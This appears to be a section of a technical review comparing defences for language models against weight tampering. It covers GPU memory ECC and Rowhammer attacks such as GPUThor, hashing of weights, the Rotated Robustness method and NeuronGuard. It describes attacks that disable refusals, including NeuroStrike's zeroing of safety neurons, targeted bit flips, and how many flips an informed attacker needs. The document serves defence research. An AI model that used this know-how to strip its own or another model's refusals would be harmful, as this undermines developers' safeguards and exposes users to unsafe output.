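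All four tests in the table used image classifiers, so they don't show how well these defences would protect a language model's refusals from an informed attacker.

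## When is it better to protect or change the whole model?

Selective protection always leaves an informed attacker with other weights to try. A defender can avoid this by protecting the whole model equally, or by changing the model so that no small group of weights matters so much. Many computers already include some equal protection, so it may add less overhead than it seems.

### Error correction in current hardware

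Memory with built-in ECC protects everything stored in it, so nobody has to decide which weights matter. NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs that run large models, advises users to turn ECC on. The products covered by this advice include workstation and data-centre GPUs and Jetson, a line of small computers for devices such as robots, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Some Hopper and Blackwell GPUs also have ECC inside the memory chips, and it turns on automatically.

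On other GPUs, ECC is optional. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues report that ECC on the RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, takes up 6.5% of the memory, reduces memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%. Systems therefore leave ECC off by default. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC off.

The error-correcting code in these GPUs appears to add one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data, enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. When an Ampere GPU (the A6000's generation) detects an error it can't repair, it stops all running programs and needs a reset. This prevents most silent damage but gives an attacker a way to shut the machine down.

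In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues caused about one such failure per hour on an A6000 with ECC on, and they estimate one every 20 minutes for the more vulnerable A5000. Recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes, so an attacker could keep an A5000 out of service for as much as half the time. The researchers also gained full control of the host computer despite ECC. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, there is no patch, and they believe a fix requires new hardware.

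NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, operators should turn ECC on but not treat it as complete protection. They should also restrict which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and use data-centre GPUs where security matters most. The GPUThor tests used four GPUs with GDDR6 memory, so the results may not apply to the many data-centre GPUs that use another type, HBM.

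Newer GPUs also limit the consequences of an error. NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* lists five chip families that can replace a faulty memory row with a spare one. Three of them can also keep an error from affecting other programs. Neither feature lets the error-correcting code repair more bits. According to *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, a code strong enough to survive the failure of a whole memory chip would be expensive and impractical because a GPU fetches each piece of data from a single chip.

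### Where selection saves something

Ordinary ECC takes up so little memory that protecting only selected weights can't save much. Selection can save more with stronger codes, which need more memory. The table shows the extra memory for a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights, which takes up 8 gigabytes.

| Code | What it protects | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| One repair per 16 bytes | every bit | 0.5 GB |
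| SANAI's stronger code | every bit | 14.7 GB |
| SANAI's stronger code | top three bits of 20% of the weights | 1.1 GB |

Protecting only selected weights therefore saves the most where ordinary ECC isn't strong enough, such as in memory that runs at very low voltage. It also helps on small devices without ECC, and in chips still being designed, where a smaller decoder leaves room for other circuits.

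On a data-centre GPU whose ECC is always on, protecting only selected weights saves nothing, although a defender could add a second, stronger code to those weights. On a workstation GPU, a defender could replace ECC with selective protection and recover some speed and memory. But this would leave everything else in memory unprotected, including program code and the tables that control which program can access which data. The GPUBreach attack targets those tables, so this would be a poor trade on a shared machine.

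### Checking every weight

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A hash is therefore much harder to evade than RADAR's two-bit checksums, where two well-chosen bit flips can cancel each other out.

*BadEngram* (2026), a paper about planting backdoors in language models, describes a check of this kind. The developer publishes a signed list of hashes for every file in a model, and the user's computer checks the files against the list before loading the model. In a test on a full-size model, the check accepted the original files and rejected the altered ones. The check can't detect a model that was already malicious when the developer signed it, or weights that change in memory after loading.

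To catch later changes, the computer must repeat the check while the model runs. *Sentry* (2025) calculates hashes on the GPU, so the weights don't have to be sent elsewhere. Copying all the layers into one block before hashing takes as much extra memory as the model, but hashing each layer separately doesn't need that copy. For a model too large for the GPU's memory, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes loading and checking one piece at a time.

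Modern GPUs can read more than 700 gigabytes per second from their own memory, so reading a 16-gigabyte model takes about 23 milliseconds. If hashing is as fast as reading, checking the whole model once a minute would use about 0.04% of the running time. BARE-AI's continuous monitoring added about 10%.

Checking the weights before every use is much slower. *Rotated Robustness* tested RADAR's checksums on an H200, a recent data-centre GPU. The checksums added at most 4.9% to the time four language models took to read a prompt, but they more than doubled the time the two largest took to write each token of a reply. An extra pass through the weights adds little when a model reads a long prompt, because the model uses each weight for many tokens at once, but in writing a reply it goes through all the weights again for every token. Checking once every 100 tokens would reduce the added time to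 a little over 1%.

How often to check depends on how fast an attacker can work. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that long intervals between checks can be safe, partly because earlier researchers needed about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful bit flip on a GPU. That figure is now out of date, since GPUThor produced about 7,000 times as many flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer on the same type of GPU with ECC off.

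After finding a changed weight, the defender still needs a clean copy to reload. Reloading on a fixed schedule removes damage without checking for it, but it interrupts service even when nothing is wrong.

Weight checks also miss damage to the attention cache, which several users' requests may share. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of the cache when it is complete and again whenever the model reuses it. If the two hashes differ, the system discards the block and recomputes it.

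### Rotating the weights

Rotated Robustness, which two researchers first published in March 2026, makes individual weights matter less. In language models, a few inputs to each layer are much larger than the rest, so errors in the weights that multiply them do the most harm. The researchers examined three bits that could each ruin a different model. Each bit was in a weight whose input was the largest or second largest of the 768 to 4,096 inputs to its layer.

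The method mixes the inputs so that none is extremely large. It multiplies the inputs X by a matrix Q, and the weights W by Qᵀ, which is Q with its rows and columns swapped. Q is orthogonal, which means that QQᵀ is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The output Y therefore stays the same:

Y = XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The computer stores QᵀW instead of W and calculates XQ as the model runs. For a unit with four inputs, one possible rotation replaces any four numbers a, b, c and d with half of each of these sums: a + b + c + d, a − b + c − d, a + b − c − d and a − b − c + d.

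| | Inputs | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | 20, 2, 0, 2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2 | 8.8 |
| After rotation | 12, 8, 10, 10 | 0.4, 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 8.8 |

Before the rotation, an error of 1 in the first weight changes the output by 20. Afterwards, the same error in any weight changes it by at most 12. The benefit grows with the number of inputs, because spreading one large input evenly over n positions divides it by √n, or by 64 when there are 4,096 inputs.

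The outputs match exactly only before quantization, because the rotated weights round differently from the originals. But in the March tests on Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 5.03 both with and without the rotation.

After 50 flips chosen by progressive bit search, the rotated Llama-2-7B scored 43.9% on part of the MMLU test, compared with 45.2% for the unprotected model before the attack. The unprotected model's score fell to about chance within five flips. However, the rotated model's perplexity rose to 26.25, so the attack did more damage than the MMLU score suggests. The rotation added 0.31% to storage and 9.1% to running time.

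The researchers redesigned the method in a version dated November 2026. The March version handled each unusually large input separately, while the new one sorts all the inputs by their largest observed values and mixes the largest most thoroughly. After 100 flips, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 5.31, compared with 5.18 without protection or attack, and Qwen2.5-7B's was 6.84, compared with 6.13. The much smaller OPT-125M survived 75 flips but failed before 100, with failure defined as a perplexity above 100. Random flips caused no failures in 1,000 trials.

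On the H200, the new version increased storage by 0.1–0.6%, prompt-reading time by 5.2–14.1% and time per token by 0.5–9.8%. It needs no retraining.

### Does the rotation need a map?

The list of inputs sorted by size is a simple sensitivity map. To test whether it matters, the researchers kept the amount of mixing the same but assigned the inputs to it at random. After 100 flips, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was about 181,000 with the random assignment and 5.31 with the map. The map also did better in all 11 other comparisons. This is some of the clearest evidence that a sensitivity map can improve a defence, because the two versions differed only in the map.

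A defender can also skip the map and mix all the inputs thoroughly. QuaRot, a method designed to reduce rounding errors, does this with a random rotation. After 100 flips, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.25% on part of MMLU with QuaRot and 71.50% with Rotated Robustness. On the smallest models, QuaRot eventually failed and Rotated Robustness did better. QuaRot also added 13.9–68.2% to the time for reading a prompt, so the main benefit of the map for larger models is speed.

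The researchers also calculated that an informed attacker would have to change 1,906 bits in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B to reproduce each model's single-bit failure, compared with two bits in a model protected by RADAR. The March version called such an attack physically impossible. The November version is more careful, noting that these figures apply only to copying a known fault and that a different attack might need fewer flips.

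An attacker could also target values that the method doesn't rotate. The method protects the 8-bit weights in a model's linear layers, which multiply inputs by weights and add the results. It doesn't protect the embeddings, the normalization layers (which keep values in a steady range) or the scale factors that convert stored integers back to weights. Many of these are high-precision numbers, the kind that Abumandour and colleagues found most dangerous to flip in image classifiers.

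### Training other neurons to refuse

Rotation spreads out the effect of an error without changing what the model has learned. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses training to spread the ability to refuse harmful requests over more neurons. It is mainly meant to counter NeuroStrike, which disables the neurons most involved in refusal. The attack made an undefended Llama-3.1-8B give unsafe replies to 89% of harmful requests.

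NeuronGuard first makes a map. For each layer, it trains a simple classifier to tell 750 harmful requests from 750 harmless ones using the outputs of the layer's neurons. It marks the 5% of neurons that point most strongly to a harmful request. It then trains the model to reduce

safety loss = L₁ + L₂ + D

L₁ measures how far the model is from refusing harmful requests when it runs normally, and L₂ measures the same thing with the marked neurons set to zero. D measures how much the model's predictions differ between the two conditions. Because the marked neurons can't contribute to L₂, other neurons have to learn to produce the refusal. NeuronGuard makes a new map every 200 training steps, and it then marks any neurons that have taken over this role.

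The model learns the developer's own task at the same time, and the two goals often push the weights in opposite directions. If the gradient for one goal is (2, 1) and the gradient for the other is (−1, 0), their first numbers have opposite signs. NeuronGuard picks one of the two gradients at random and removes the conflicting part, for example by changing (2, 1) to (0, 1). Without this step, accuracy at judging film reviews fell from 92% to 59%.

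The table shows NeuroStrike's success rate, in percent, and how the defence affected accuracy on school mathematics problems. SafeNeuron is an earlier defence that freezes the safety neurons during training.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | With SafeNeuron | With NeuronGuard | Maths accuracy, no defence | With NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89 | 22 | 4 | 65 | 62 |
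| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 21 | 2 | 65 | 58 |
| Falcon3-7B | 81 | 28 | 2 | 68 | 66 |

In tests on models trained to judge film reviews, NeuronGuard also reduced the success rate of five kinds of jailbreak prompt from 15–41% to at most 1%.

Gao and colleagues protected Llama better when they refreshed the map often during training. NeuroStrike succeeded 29% of the time when they made the map once before training, 26% when they refreshed it every 800 steps, and 1% when they refreshed it every 50 steps. Refreshing it every 50 steps increased training time from 14 minutes to 44. They did not try switching off randomly chosen neurons, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right ones.

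It is also unclear why the method works. Training with L₁ alone left NeuroStrike's success rate at 71%. Adding L₂ should have helped by making other neurons take over, but the rate rose to 78%. It fell to 4% only with D added as well, so switching neurons off during training isn't enough by itself.

Gao and colleagues offer a proof that the method lowers an upper limit on the attack's success. They assume that a layer has s safety neurons and that an attacker can exploit each with probability α. The chance of exploiting at least one is

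P = 1 − (1 − α)ˢ

If α is 1% and s is 100, P is 63%. If NeuronGuard switches off 80 of those neurons, leaving 20 to exploit, P falls to 18%. But NeuronGuard switches neurons off only during training, so they are active in the finished model. The formula also implies that spreading refusal over more neurons would help the attacker, which is the opposite of the method's purpose. Because of these two problems, the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

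Two of those experiments used informed attackers. One repeatedly looked for new safety neurons and removed them, and the other used a more flexible classifier to find them. Their success rates against Llama fell from 83% to 9% and from 75% to 5%, respectively. But both did worse than NeuroStrike against the undefended model, so stronger informed attacks may be possible.

None of these tests used bit flips. Switching off a neuron has the same effect as changing many weights, so a model that keeps refusing after that might also keep refusing after a few flips aimed at refusal. But one flip in an exponent can produce a huge value, which may be much more disruptive than setting a value to zero. Gao and colleagues did not report whether the protected models refused more harmless requests.

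### Comparing and combining the approaches

The table compares the main options. The costs come from different models and machines, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Approach | Cost | Retraining | What it covers | Does it need a correct map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective error correction (SANAI) | 14% more memory at 20% coverage, or none if the check bits are hidden | no | chosen layers | yes |
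| Memory ECC | 6.5% of memory and 3–10% more time on an A6000 | no | everything in that memory, one wrong bit per block | no |
| Hashing all weights | depends on how often it runs | no | every weight, but detection only | no |
| Rotated Robustness | under 1% more storage, up to 14% more time | no | 8-bit weights in linear layers | yes, unless it mixes all inputs thoroughly |
| NeuronGuard | longer training, no cost in use | yes | refusal when neurons are disabled | yes, with regular updates |

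On a server, it is sensible to start with ECC and regular hash checks, because a mistake in a sensitivity map can't weaken them. Rotation is worth adding if an attacker might cause more errors than ECC can repair, since it limits the harm before the next hash check. NeuronGuard addresses a different problem and suits only developers who can train the model.

These methods could work together, but researchers have tested few combinations. Ahmadilivani and colleagues found that MSET withstood more random errors when combined with ordinary ECC. The papers on Rotated Robustness and NeuronGuard do not test their methods with ECC, hashing or selective protection.

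Selective protection could complement rotation if it covered the parts that rotation leaves out, such as the scale factors. In the H200 tests, each group of weights that produced one output shared a 32-bit scale. For a group of 4,096 8-bit weights, the scale needs about 0.1% as much memory as the weights, so two extra copies would add only 0.2%. Selecting weights within the rotated layers would probably help less, because rotation is meant to remove the differences between weights that make it useful to protect only a few.

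A developer could also train a model with NeuronGuard and rotate it afterwards. The rotation wouldn't change the model's outputs before rounding, so it should preserve the new refusal behaviour. Quantization could still weaken that behaviour, so the developer would need to retest refusals on the final version.
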